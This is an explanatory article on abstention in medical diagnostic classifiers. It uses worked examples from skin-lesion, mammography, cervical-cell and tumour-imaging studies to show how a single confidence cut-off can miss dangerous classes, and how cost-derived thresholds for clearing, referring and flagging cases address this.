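# Abstention in medical diagnosis when some errors cost more than others

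## What it means for a diagnostic model to abstain

A diagnostic model abstains when it passes a case to a human instead of diagnosing it. Engineers have worked on classifiers with this option since the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers call it selective prediction or classification with a reject option, among other names. Medical software has been slow to adopt it. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued that a medical model should be able to output "I don't know", much as a physician asks a colleague about an unusual case. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

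### A patient's route through the clinic

In England, a GP who finds a suspicious mole can refer the patient to the National Health Service (NHS) urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. In some clinics, staff then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic (magnifying) lens and upload the picture to DERM, an image-analysis system from Skin Analytics. NICE, which evaluates health technologies for the NHS, describes the next steps in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven types, from melanoma to benign. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides on a plan.

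A model can do three things with such a case. It can **clear** the case, calling it benign with no human review. It can **refer** the case, abstaining and passing it to a human. Or it can **flag** the case as dangerous, so that the patient goes straight to an urgent appointment. DERM merges referring and flagging, since a dermatologist sees both the suspicious and the doubtful lesions. When a lesion has features of several types, DERM picks the most severe type.

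Whether DERM can clear patients without a clinician depends on how a clinic sets it up. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that around 30% of cases could leave the pathway after the software labels them benign. It advises clinics to consider starting with a second reading by a clinician, and to use the software alone only once they have confidence in it. For patients with black or brown skin, a clinician continues to do the second reading throughout a three-year period of evidence gathering. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

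Breast screening has a similar arrangement. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed that software handle the mammograms it can assess with high certainty and that a radiologist read the rest. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed a tool of this kind through 461,818 examinations, of which it tagged 56.7% as normal. The tool also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists to suspicious images. Radiologists working with the tool accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. Radiologists kept the final decision, so the normal tag was still only advice.

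### From class probabilities to an uncertainty score

A classifier typically outputs one probability per class for each image, and the probabilities add up to 100%. A lesion might get 70% for benign, 22% for atypical naevus (an irregular mole) and 8% for melanoma. The probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 8% of all lesions that get 8% for melanoma are melanomas. Many networks need a correction after training to be calibrated.

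To decide when to abstain, a system reduces the output to a single number. The simplest is the probability of the top class, which is 70% in the example. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical-cell images, describes this probability as the standard baseline and computes it after calibration.

Entropy depends on the whole distribution. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has the same share. Suppose DERM's seven types were the classes and benign had 70%. The entropy would be 0.88 bits if one other class held the remaining 30% and 1.66 bits if the other six shared it equally, but the top-class probability would be 70% in both cases. Neither score depends on *which* class holds the remainder, so a lesion with 22% for melanoma and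 8% for naevus gets the same scores as the one above.

A third kind of score measures disagreement among predictions for the same patient. A developer can train several networks on the same data (an ensemble), or run one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units (Monte Carlo dropout), and measure the spread of the predictions. Kompa and colleagues demonstrated the idea for heart disease by drawing 1,000 resampled datasets from a public collection of patient records and fitting a simple risk model to each. For two patients with average predicted risks of 55% and 65%, the predictions had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. Kompa and colleagues would seek more information about the patient with the larger spread before making a clinical decision.

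Networks can agree completely even when the top-class probability is low, as when ten networks all give a lesion a 50% chance of melanoma. Here the uncertainty comes from the image, and a larger training set would not remove it (aleatoric uncertainty). When the networks disagree, the training data do not determine what the probability should be (epistemic uncertainty), and more data could help.

Whichever of these scores a system uses, it usually applies a uniform threshold, meaning the same cut-off regardless of which diagnoses are being considered. If the model is confident enough, the system accepts its top class. Otherwise, it refers the case to a human.

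### Coverage and selective risk

A false negative is a patient who has the disease but tests negative. Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease who test positive. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. For example, according to NICE, 6% of patients urgently referred for suspected skin cancer in the UK are confirmed to have cancer.

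When a model can abstain, its error rate means little without its coverage, the share of all cases that the model decides itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, with all classes pooled. If *g*(*x*) is 1 when the model decides case *x* and 0 when it refers the case, then coverage is the average of *g*(*x*), and selective risk is the average of *error* × *g*(*x*), divided by coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives both formulas in this form. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the chance of a silent failure, an error that no reviewer will see because the system accepted the case.

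Moving the cut-off changes both coverage and selective risk, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model classifies ten lesions, ranked from its most to its least confident prediction, and gets the seventh and tenth wrong. If it answers only the first six, coverage is 60% and selective risk is zero. Adding the seventh raises the risk to 1 in 7, or about 14%. Adding the eighth, which is correct, lowers it to 12.5%, and at full coverage it is 20%. A good confidence score ranks wrong predictions last, so the model abstains on those first.

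Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, where lower is better, but a clinic works at one point on the curve. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment showing that a referral policy can do better than another at coverages of 50 to 70%, do worse at 80%, and still have the smaller area. The area also pools the classes. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy alone is often an inadequate measure when one class is much rarer than the others, and in a diagnostic service the rare class is usually the disease.

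### Four measures of missed disease

Abstention also makes "recall" ambiguous, because a melanoma that the model refers for review is neither found nor missed until someone has looked at it. Papers count these cases differently, so their recall figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

In a hypothetical clinic, ten of 200 patients have melanoma. The model clears 140 patients, refers 50 to dermatologists and flags 10 for biopsy. Of the ten melanomas, it clears two, refers four and flags four. Dermatologists recognise three of the four referred melanomas, and biopsies confirm all four flagged ones. Coverage is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The model's errors are the two melanomas it cleared and the six harmless lesions it flagged, so the selective risk is 8 out of 150, or 5.3%.

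| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In this clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared-miss rate | Melanomas the model clears | All melanomas | 2/10 = 20% |
| Retained miss rate | Melanomas the model clears | Melanomas the model decides itself | 2/6 = 33% |
| System recall | Melanomas that model and reviewers find together | All melanomas | 7/10 = 70% |
| Residual prevalence | Melanomas the model clears | All cleared cases | 2/140 = 1.4% |

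The same two patients produce the 20%, the 33% and the 1.4%.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, base their method on the retained miss rate, which they compute separately for each true class. They leave referred cases out of the denominator because a rule may make few errors merely by rarely making a decision. A model that refers everybody, for example, has a cleared-miss rate of zero. But the retained miss rate can rise even when no more patients are harmed. Suppose the model referred the four melanomas that it now flags, and the dermatologists caught them all. The same two patients would go home undiagnosed, yet the retained miss rate would rise from 33% to 100%, since those two would be the only melanomas the model had decided on. The cleared-miss rate is therefore better for counting harmed patients, provided that coverage is reported with it to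 expose a model that hardly ever decides.

Residual prevalence is the probability that a cleared patient's lesion is a melanoma. This is useful to the patient, but as a measure of safety for the clinic it can make the model look safer than it is, because it can be low simply because the disease is rare. If the model cleared all 200 patients, it would miss every melanoma, yet residual prevalence would be only 5%. Rava and Gang make the more general point that a low error rate among the cases that receive a label does not guarantee a low error rate among the patients who truly belong to a class.

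The German mammography figures show how hard these quantities are to observe. In the group whose radiologists used the tool, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference anyway, and 20 of those turned out to be cancers. If all the women tagged normal had been sent home on the tag alone, residual prevalence would have been at least 1.3 per 10,000. It could have been higher, because the 20 exclude any cancers that the radiologists also missed. The denominator for a cleared-miss rate would instead be the number of all women in the group who had breast cancer.

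Of the four measures, only system recall depends on the reviewers. In the imaginary clinic, the model clears two of the ten melanomas, which limits system recall to 80%. The reviewing dermatologists miss one more, which lowers it to 70%.

### Chow's rule

The uniform threshold goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer who in the 1950s studied machines for reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Such a machine could reject a smudged character and leave it for manual inspection. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow worked out when it should do so. The machine should accept the most probable class if its probability reaches a fixed threshold, and reject the character otherwise. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

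The constant depends on the cost of a rejection. Suppose a correct decision costs 0, any error costs 1, and rejecting a case (referring it) costs *c*. Choosing the top class then has an expected cost of one minus its probability, so referral has the lower expected cost whenever that probability is below 1 − *c*. If the probabilities are right, the error rate among accepted cases cannot exceed *c*. Chow's 1970 paper also showed how errors fall as rejections rise, an early version of what the risk-coverage curve describes. The first rejections remove the most errors, and each further reduction in errors requires more rejections.

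*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, where the model abstains if the probability falls in a band around one half. For *c* = 0.2, the model clears a lesion if the probability of melanoma is below 20%, flags it if the probability is above 80%, and refers it to a human in between. A patient with a 19% chance of melanoma therefore goes home without a human having looked at the picture.

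That result follows from giving every error the same weight, as Chow acknowledged. The 1957 paper begins with the general case, in which each kind of misreading has its own weight and the best machine takes whichever action, including rejection, has the lowest expected loss. For example, reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. Chow wrote that when errors differ in this way, minimising the error rate is no longer the appropriate criterion.

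## Why one uncertainty threshold can miss the dangerous class

A system can follow Chow's rule exactly, with accurate probabilities, and still send home nearly half of the patients who have melanoma. The clinic in the following example is invented.

### Ten thousand lesions and one cut-off

The clinic photographs 10,000 lesions, of which 250 are melanomas. Its model gives calibrated probabilities for two classes, benign and melanoma. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the probability of melanoma takes only five values. The system accepts the more probable class if its probability is at least 0.90 and otherwise refers the lesion to a dermatologist.

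| Probability of melanoma | Lesions | Melanomas | Top class and its probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 7,000 | 14 | Benign, 0.998 | Clear |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 | Benign, 0.98 | Clear |
| 0.08 | 700 | 56 | Benign, 0.92 | Clear |
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | Benign, 0.70 | Refer |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | Melanoma, 0.80 | Refer |

The system refers 300 lesions and clears the other 9,700, so coverage is 97%. It flags nothing, because no lesion reaches 0.90 for melanoma. The cleared lesions include 14 + 40 + 56 = 110 melanomas, so the selective risk is 110 out of 9,700, or 1.13%. The cleared-miss rate is 110 out of 250 melanomas, or 44%. Even if the dermatologists recognise every melanoma they see, system recall cannot exceed 56%.

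By the usual measures, abstention has worked well here. Without it, the model would clear the 200 lesions at 0.30 and flag the 100 at 0.80. In all, it would miss 170 melanomas and flag 20 harmless lesions, an error rate of 1.9%. Referring 3% of the lesions cuts the error rate among the rest by two fifths, to 1.13%, well below the 10% that Chow's rule allows at this cut-off. The score also picks lesions far better than chance, since the 300 referred include 140 melanomas and a random 300 would include seven or eight. A developer who looks only at coverage and selective risk has no reason to suspect a problem.

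Better calibration would not help, because the probabilities in the example are already exact.

### An 8% risk of melanoma counts as 92% confidence

Just over half of the cleared melanomas come from the 700 lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.08, more than three times the clinic's average risk of 2.5%. The system accepts the benign label for these lesions because its probability is 0.92. This top-class probability is the chance that the predicted label is right, whatever that label is. An 8% chance of being wrong may be acceptable when the mistake is a needless biopsy, but the system applies the same cut-off here, where the mistake is an untreated melanoma.

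The system withholds the melanoma label from the 100 lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.80 because 20 of them are benign, so a dermatologist looks at all 100. No dermatologist looks at the 700 lesions with a probability of 0.08, although 56 of them are melanomas.

With two classes, switching from top-class probability to entropy changes nothing, because both scores depend only on how far *p*, the probability of melanoma, is from one half. The top-class probability is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it is 0.92 at both *p* = 0.08 and *p* = 0.92, and the entropy is 0.40 bits at both. Every cut-off on one score therefore has an exact equivalent on the other. The equivalent of 0.90 is 0.47 bits, and the lesions at 0.08 still pass. The developer could raise the top-class cut-off above 0.92, but this would also delay patients with a 92% chance of melanoma, who should go straight to an urgent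 appointment. Separate thresholds for clearing and flagging, derived from the costs of each error, avoid this problem.

Some systems take costs into account only after deciding whether to abstain. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) describes software that estimates the risk of depression from interview transcripts or social media posts. The software runs its network 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and abstains if the variance of the predictions is above 0.025 or if the text contains too little evidence about symptoms. Neither condition depends on the costs of different errors. If it doesn't abstain, the software recommends either routine monitoring or follow-up screening. It counts a missed case of depression as twice as costly as an unnecessary screening recommendation, so it recommends screening once the probability of depression exceeds one third.

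The variance cut-off does not account for how close a prediction is to the point where the recommendation changes, or for which mistake is likely on either side of that point. For example, suppose a person's 30 predictions average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance is 0.0225, so the software does not abstain, and it recommends routine monitoring. But if the predictions are roughly bell-shaped, about 12 of them are above one third, the level above which screening is the better choice. Suppose another person's predictions average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The variance is 0.029, so the software abstains, even though almost every prediction is above one third.

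Saidi and Almulla report that the software abstained in 8.7% of cases, recommended monitoring in 68.4% and recommended follow-up screening in 22.9%. They do not report how many people with depression were in the monitoring group. That number cannot be calculated from the classifier's sensitivity of 0.82, measured on 189 interviews, because the sensitivity is not broken down by action. Saidi and Almulla also describe the 2:1 ratio as an experimental assumption and head several of their results tables "Expected", so the figures need to be read with caution.

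### Pooled error mostly measures the common class

Because selective risk pools the classes, each one counts in proportion to its share of the cases that the model decides itself. With two classes,

selective risk = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂,

where *s* is the share of decided cases that belong to a class and *e* is the error rate within that class. In the invented clinic, melanomas make up 1.13% of the decided cases and the system gets every one of them wrong. Benign lesions make up the other 98.87% and the system gets every one of them right. The selective risk is therefore 1.13% × 100% + 98.87% × 0%, or 1.13%. The system could not do worse on the melanomas it decides itself, and the pooled figure still looks excellent.

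A limit on the overall error rate does little to prevent missed melanomas unless it is well below the prevalence of the disease. Of the 10,000 lesions, 2.5% are melanomas, so a contract that required an error rate below 3% would allow the clinic to clear all of them, including every melanoma.

A classifier can be right on most cases and still miss most of the rarer class. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) tested a network that sorted brain scans into high-grade and low-grade gliomas. It was right on 74% of 1,032 image slices but recognised only 19 of the 212 low-grade ones. Calling every slice high-grade would have been right 79% of the time. Here the rarer class is the less dangerous one, but the arithmetic is the same when the rarer class is a cancer. The result is based on slices, not patients, and slices from one patient could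 appear in both the training and the test data.

The area under the risk-coverage curve has the same problem. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam trained two small networks to separate normal from abnormal cervical cells, using 917 images and five-fold cross-validation. They compared the better network with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of both. The ensemble reduced the area from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and had the smaller area in all five folds.

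Albzour and Lam also counted the errors when each model had to classify every image. The ensemble made 25 errors and the single network made 31. The ensemble called 11 normal cells abnormal, compared with 21 for the single network, but it called 14 abnormal cells normal, compared with 10. The difference of four misses is small enough to be chance. Albzour and Lam note that the area under the curve gives both kinds of error equal weight, although a missed abnormality is more serious in screening, and they suggest a version of the curve based on clinical cost as the next step.

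Abnormal cells are also the majority in this dataset, at 675 of the 917 images, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal. Missed abnormalities therefore count for more in the pooled error here than they would in practice. Suppose both models kept the same error rates on 10,000 images, of which 500 were abnormal. The ensemble would make about 440 errors and the single network about 830, so the ensemble would look nearly twice as good, even though it would miss about ten of the 500 abnormal cells and the single network about seven. The extra misses would barely change the total. This calculation only illustrates the weighting, because Albzour and Lam warn against treating their error rates as estimates of screening performance.

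Conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee, can meet its guarantee overall but fail to meet it for a rare class, because the guarantee is an average over all cases.

### One number for every kind of doubt

With more than two diagnoses, some kinds of uncertainty can matter much more to the patient than others. Suppose the clinic's model now separates naevi (ordinary moles), seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths) and melanomas. It assesses two lesions as follows.

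| Lesion | Naevus | Keratosis | Melanoma | Top-class probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 1.04 bits |
| B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.54 bits |

With a cut-off of 0.90 on top-class probability, the system refers lesion A and clears lesion B. Any entropy cut-off between the two values in the table gives the same result. But the model splits almost all of lesion A's probability between two harmless growths, and the patient could go home with either. Lesion B is 16 times as likely as lesion A to be a melanoma.

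Neither score depends on which class holds the remaining probability, so no cut-off on either can single out lesions with a high risk of melanoma.

Merging the two harmless classes before computing the score would avoid an unnecessary referral but still miss the possible melanoma. Lesion A would have a 0.995 probability of being benign, so the system would clear it instead of referring it. Lesion B would have a 0.92 probability of being benign, and the system would still clear it. To catch lesions like B, the system needs a score that treats melanoma separately. Avoiding referrals for lesions like A still matters if the dermatologists can review only a fixed number of lesions, because it frees places that could go to lesions like B.

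A referral rule can therefore remove many errors without removing the ones that matter most. Alshamlan tested such a rule on a second model, which assigned 1,000 brain images to three types of tumour or to "no tumour". The system withheld its answer if the top-class probability was below 0.6 or the entropy was above 1.0. It withheld 18 answers (1.8%), and 12 of them were wrong. Those 12 made up 35.3% of the model's 34 errors, and the error rate fell from 3.4% across all answers to 2.2% among those that remained. Withholding 18 answers at random would have caught fewer than one error on average. In the best case, all 18 withheld answers would have been wrong, and the rate would have fallen to 1.6%.

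The study breaks down the 34 errors by true class, but only for the results before the rule withheld any answers. The model mislabelled 23 meningiomas, 8 gliomas and 3 pituitary tumours. It mistook 33 of these for another type of tumour and labelled the other one "no tumour", the error that could end a patient's investigation if software cleared scans by itself. The study did not keep the individual predictions, so it is impossible to tell whether the rule caught that error.

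The model gave 22 wrong answers after withholding. Gliomas and pituitary tumours account for only 11 errors altogether, so between 11 and 22 of those wrong answers were for meningiomas. That is 3.6% to 7.2% of the 306 meningiomas. A hospital could not tell from this result how well the rule protects patients with any one type of tumour.

The pooled result is provisional. Alshamlan worked out the split of 12 wrong and 6 correct answers from three recorded totals, and acknowledges that the developers may have chosen the cut-offs on the same 1,000 images. If so, the result would be too favourable.

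### Misses made with high confidence

In the invented clinic, the model gives 7,000 lesions a melanoma probability of 0.002, and 14 of them are melanomas. The model is 99.8% confident that each of these lesions is benign, and it is correct for 6,986 of them. Since all 7,000 have the same score, any cut-off that refers one of the 14 melanomas refers every lesion in the clinic.

A confidence cut-off can refer a missed melanoma only if the system also refers every case with lower confidence. This requires few extra referrals if the miss is among the least confident cases, but if it is among the most confident, the system would have to refer almost every case, which is impractical however carefully the developer tunes the cut-off.

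The number of misses at full coverage can be a misleading measure of a system that abstains. In the Pap smear study, the ensemble made no errors on the 72.8% of images where it was most confident. The 14 abnormal cells it missed were therefore all among the other 27%, about 250 images, and a strict enough cut-off would have referred all 14. The single network made its first error once coverage passed 18.3%, and Albzour and Lam do not specify whether that error was a missed abnormality. The ensemble missed more abnormal cells than the single network when both had to classify every image, but it could still be the safer model in a system with referral.

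Albzour and Lam found the 72.8% cut-off by inspecting the test results, so it may not work on new images. They caution that it is not a validated threshold for clinical use.

*TAM-Chain* (Pham Ngoc, 2026) reports a test of a very strict cut-off on thyroid samples at a second hospital. Its system examines cells from a thyroid nodule at up to three magnifications and classifies the sample as benign, suspicious or malignant as soon as the entropy falls below the cut-off. If the entropy is still too high at the greatest magnification, the system refers the sample to a pathologist.

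Pham Ngoc tried cut-offs from 0 to 0.1 bits on 236 cases and kept the one that let the system decide the most cases without calling any suspicious or malignant sample benign. That value was 0.0010 bits, which corresponds to a top-class probability above 0.9999. On 235 further cases from the same hospital, the system decided 55% itself and missed no malignancy. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0 for this miss rate, but the interval was computed by resampling those same cases, and since they included no misses, every resample also had a miss rate of zero.

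The result did not hold at the second hospital, where the false-negative rate was 3.83% (95% confidence interval 1.16% to 7.07%). Entropy did rise on the unfamiliar slides, and the system referred 67% of cases among the 1,015 patients there, up from 45%, but it still produced false negatives. The paper's abstract includes the first hospital's false-negative rate of zero but not the second's. If the 3.83% covers only the cases the system decided itself, as the first hospital's rate does, the model was more than 99.99% confident in every false negative.

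This is a single-author preprint. Its reference labels are diagnostic categories assigned to the cell samples, so some of the "malignant" cases may not have been cancer. Still, even with an extreme cut-off and two thirds of samples referred, the system called some of the dangerous samples benign.

### Testing an existing system by true class

A hospital can check an existing system for this problem with one table. The hospital needs cases with known diagnoses, including cases the model cleared. If only referred and flagged patients have had a biopsy or follow-up, the cleared melanomas will be missing from the count. For each case, the tester records the true diagnosis, the system's action and all the class probabilities, then counts the cases by true class and action. The counts for the invented clinic are as follows.

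| True class | Cleared | Referred | Flagged | Total | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 110 | 140 | 0 | 250 | 44% |
| Benign | 9,590 | 160 | 0 | 9,750 | 98.4% |
| All lesions | 9,700 | 300 | 0 | 10,000 | 97% |

The selective risk of 1.13% belongs next to this table, which shows that all 110 errors are in the melanoma row. If the system distinguishes several dangerous diseases, each needs its own row, because a common cancer can hide missed cases of a rare one, just as benign lesions hide missed melanomas.

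The rows also make it easier to compare clinics. Suppose a second clinic sees the same melanomas but twice as many benign lesions, in the same proportions. The system would clear 19,290 lesions there, and the selective risk would halve to 0.57%, but the cleared-miss rate would still be 44%.

The next step is to sort the cleared melanomas by the model's confidence. In the example, 56 have a top-class probability of 0.92, 40 have 0.98 and 14 have 0.998. About half are only slightly above the cut-off, so a change in the referral rule could catch them. If nearly all were at 0.998, the hospital would need a better model, or a human to read the cleared cases as well.

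Small numbers limit what the table can show. A test on 1,000 lesions from the invented clinic would include about 25 melanomas, and the system would clear about 11 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the cleared-miss rate would run from 27% to 63%. The interval for the selective risk (11 errors in 970 decided cases) would run from 0.6% to 2.0%. Both intervals rest on the same 11 melanomas, even though the second looks much more precise.

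The tester needs more melanomas to narrow the first interval, and can add them from the hospital's archive if they resemble those the clinic normally sees. The melanoma row remains valid because its percentages do not depend on the number of benign lesions. But melanomas now make up a larger share of the test set than of the clinic's cases, so the tester must recalculate the selective risk using the clinic's real prevalence.

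## Turning costs into thresholds

To miss fewer melanomas, a clinic has to refer more lesions. How many more depends on three costs: C_FN for clearing a patient who has the disease, C_FP for flagging a patient who does not, and *c* for one referral. Only the ratios between them matter, so the clinic can measure them in any common unit. The simplest calculation assumes that the reviewer of referred cases is always right.

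### Putting a price on a missed melanoma

Health economists calculate these costs from money and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) calculates the benefit of treating a sick patient as the QALYs gained, multiplied by what the health system will pay for a QALY, minus the cost of treatment. A patient whose disease goes undetected loses this benefit, so it can serve as C_FN. The cost of treating a healthy patient is the price of the treatment plus the value of any QALYs lost as a result. The paper calculates the cost of a test in the same way, as its price plus the cost of any harm it does.

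Suppose the invented clinic with 10,000 lesions values a QALY at £20,000. Prompt diagnosis of a melanoma gains the patient 0.25 QALYs, worth £5,000, and treatment costs £2,000, so missing one costs a net £3,000. A needless urgent biopsy costs £100 plus 0.001 QALYs, or £120. A dermatologist's review of a photograph costs £30. Dividing each cost by the £30 for a review gives a C_FN of 100, a C_FP of 4 and a *c* of 1.

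The cost of a false alarm should include all the work that follows it. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if a mammography programme recalled 5.5% of women for further assessment instead of 3.2%, its radiologists' workload would rise from 6.2 to 10.8 working years. This increase would exceed the time saved by letting software replace one of the two people who read each mammogram.

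*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compares several ways of dividing mammograms between software and radiologists. When one radiologist and the software read every mammogram, screening cost €8,439 less than conventional double reading and patients gained 8.8 QALYs. When the software alone read the mammograms it scored from 0 to 7 for risk, screening cost €29,376 less than double reading, but patients gained only 5.2 QALYs. Removing the radiologist from these low-risk mammograms saved another €20,937 and gave up 3.6 QALYs, or about €5,800 per QALY lost. A health system that pays more than this for a QALY elsewhere should keep the radiologist, although these savings leave out the later cost of treating cancer.

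Clinicians can also supply the ratios without pricing anything. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking a doctor for the maximum number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. A dermatologist who answers 26 accepts 25 needless biopsies for each melanoma found, so C_FN is 25 times C_FP, as in the invented clinic. To get the cost of a referral, the clinic could ask how many photographs the dermatologist would review to catch one melanoma that the software would otherwise clear. The answer in this clinic is 100.

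A patient's own threshold also shows how much worse the patient considers one error than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked groups of postgraduate students with experience in healthcare to list and discuss the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act. Each student then weighed the harms by dividing 100 points among them. The points given to the harms of needless action set the threshold. If those harms get 25 points, for example, clinicians should act once the probability of disease exceeds 25%.

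### From three costs to two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that a lesion is a melanoma. Clearing the lesion costs C_FN if it is a melanoma and nothing if it is benign, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Referring it costs *c* in either case, because the reviewer always gets the diagnosis right. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost gives the following rule:

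- clear the lesion if *p* is below *c*/C_FN (the lower threshold);
- flag it if *p* is above 1 − *c*/C_FP (the upper threshold);
- refer it if *p* is in between.

In the invented clinic, the lower threshold is 1/100, or 0.01, and the upper threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The lower threshold depends only on the cost of a review relative to that of a missed melanoma, so the cost of a needless biopsy doesn't affect it.

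A referral range exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, meaning *c*/C_FN < 1 − *c*/C_FP. This simplifies to *c* < C_FN × C_FP/(C_FN + C_FP). In the clinic, that limit is 400/104, or about 3.85. If a review cost more than that, the clinic should stop referring lesions and flag every one with a melanoma probability above C_FP/(C_FN + C_FP), or 3.8%.

If both errors cost 1, the thresholds become *c* and 1 − *c*. This is Chow's rule, which abstains in a symmetric band around one half. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, prove the general rule for a small model that can pass cases to a larger remote one. They treat the larger model's answer as the truth, which is like assuming that a reviewer is always right.

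*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a similar rule for a physician who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold and treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the physician should test and act on the result. For a diagnostic model, referral takes the place of the test.

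Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds also cover tests that make mistakes. Böttcher and Felder write the testing threshold as

[(1 − *Sp*) × *l* + *t*] / [(1 − *Sp*) × *l* + *Se* × *b*],

where *Se* is the test's sensitivity, *Sp* is its specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative), *b* is the benefit of treating a sick patient, *l* is the loss from treating a healthy one and *t* is the cost of the test. With a perfect test, *Se* and *Sp* are both 1 and the formula reduces to *t*/*b*, which is *c*/C_FN. A less accurate test, or a less accurate reviewer, narrows the band. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that these formulas recommend too little testing when a test gives a graded result, because they assume a fixed sensitivity and specificity.

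Referral can also have a higher cost for a patient with melanoma, since the review delays treatment. Pietraszek (2004), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, allows a different referral cost for each true class. Suppose the cost of a review is 1 for a benign lesion and 3 for a melanoma. The upper threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the delay is a good reason to flag more patients directly, but it gives very little reason to clear more, since the lower threshold rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0102.

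### Three rules for the same 10,000 lesions

The invented clinic's lesions have melanoma probabilities of 0.002, 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 or 0.80. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75, the system clears the 7,000 lesions at 0.002, flags the 100 at 0.80 and refers the other 2,900 for review. The 14 melanomas among the cleared lesions cost 1,400, the reviews cost 2,900 and the 20 needless biopsies cost 80, for a total of 4,380.

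| Rule | Cleared | Referred | Flagged | Melanomas cleared | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform threshold of 0.90 | 9,700 | 300 | 0 | 110 | 11,300 |
| Uniform threshold of 0.99 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 14 | 4,400 |
| Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75 | 7,000 | 2,900 | 100 | 14 | 4,380 |

The uniform threshold of 0.90 costs more than having no software at all, since a dermatologist could review every lesion for 10,000.

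Raising the uniform threshold to 0.99 removes nearly all the excess. The system then clears the same lesions as the two-threshold rule but refers the 100 lesions at 0.80 instead of flagging them, which adds 20 to the total. Moothedath and colleagues argue that a single threshold is suboptimal when the two errors have different costs. This is true in the clinic, but the difference is less than half a percent because melanoma is rare and few lesions have a high enough probability for the upper threshold to matter. If delay raised the cost of reviewing a melanoma to 3, the difference would grow to 180.

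With two classes and a rare disease, most of the harm comes from choosing the cut-off by its pooled error rate. Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the selective risk from 1.13% to 0.2% but requires ten times as many reviews. The extra 2,700 reviews catch 96 melanomas. That is about 28 reviews per melanoma, and the clinic would accept 100. A developer who looks only at the selective risk and the number of reviews could reasonably decide that the improvement is not worth the work.

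### Disagreement about the costs

Nobody can directly observe the harm of a missed melanoma, and even people who think carefully about such harms disagree. Jacobs and colleagues asked two groups when a patient with HIV should switch to second-line treatment. One group's answers gave a threshold of 24%, and the other's gave 46%. So the first group considered a missed switch about three times as harmful as a needless one, while the second considered it only about 1.2 times as harmful.

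The threshold also depends on how people are asked. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, most of the sessions produced thresholds close to 50%. When students instead decided whether to treat patients described in short written cases, their decisions implied a threshold of 36%. Jacobs and colleagues note that there is no gold standard for estimating these thresholds.

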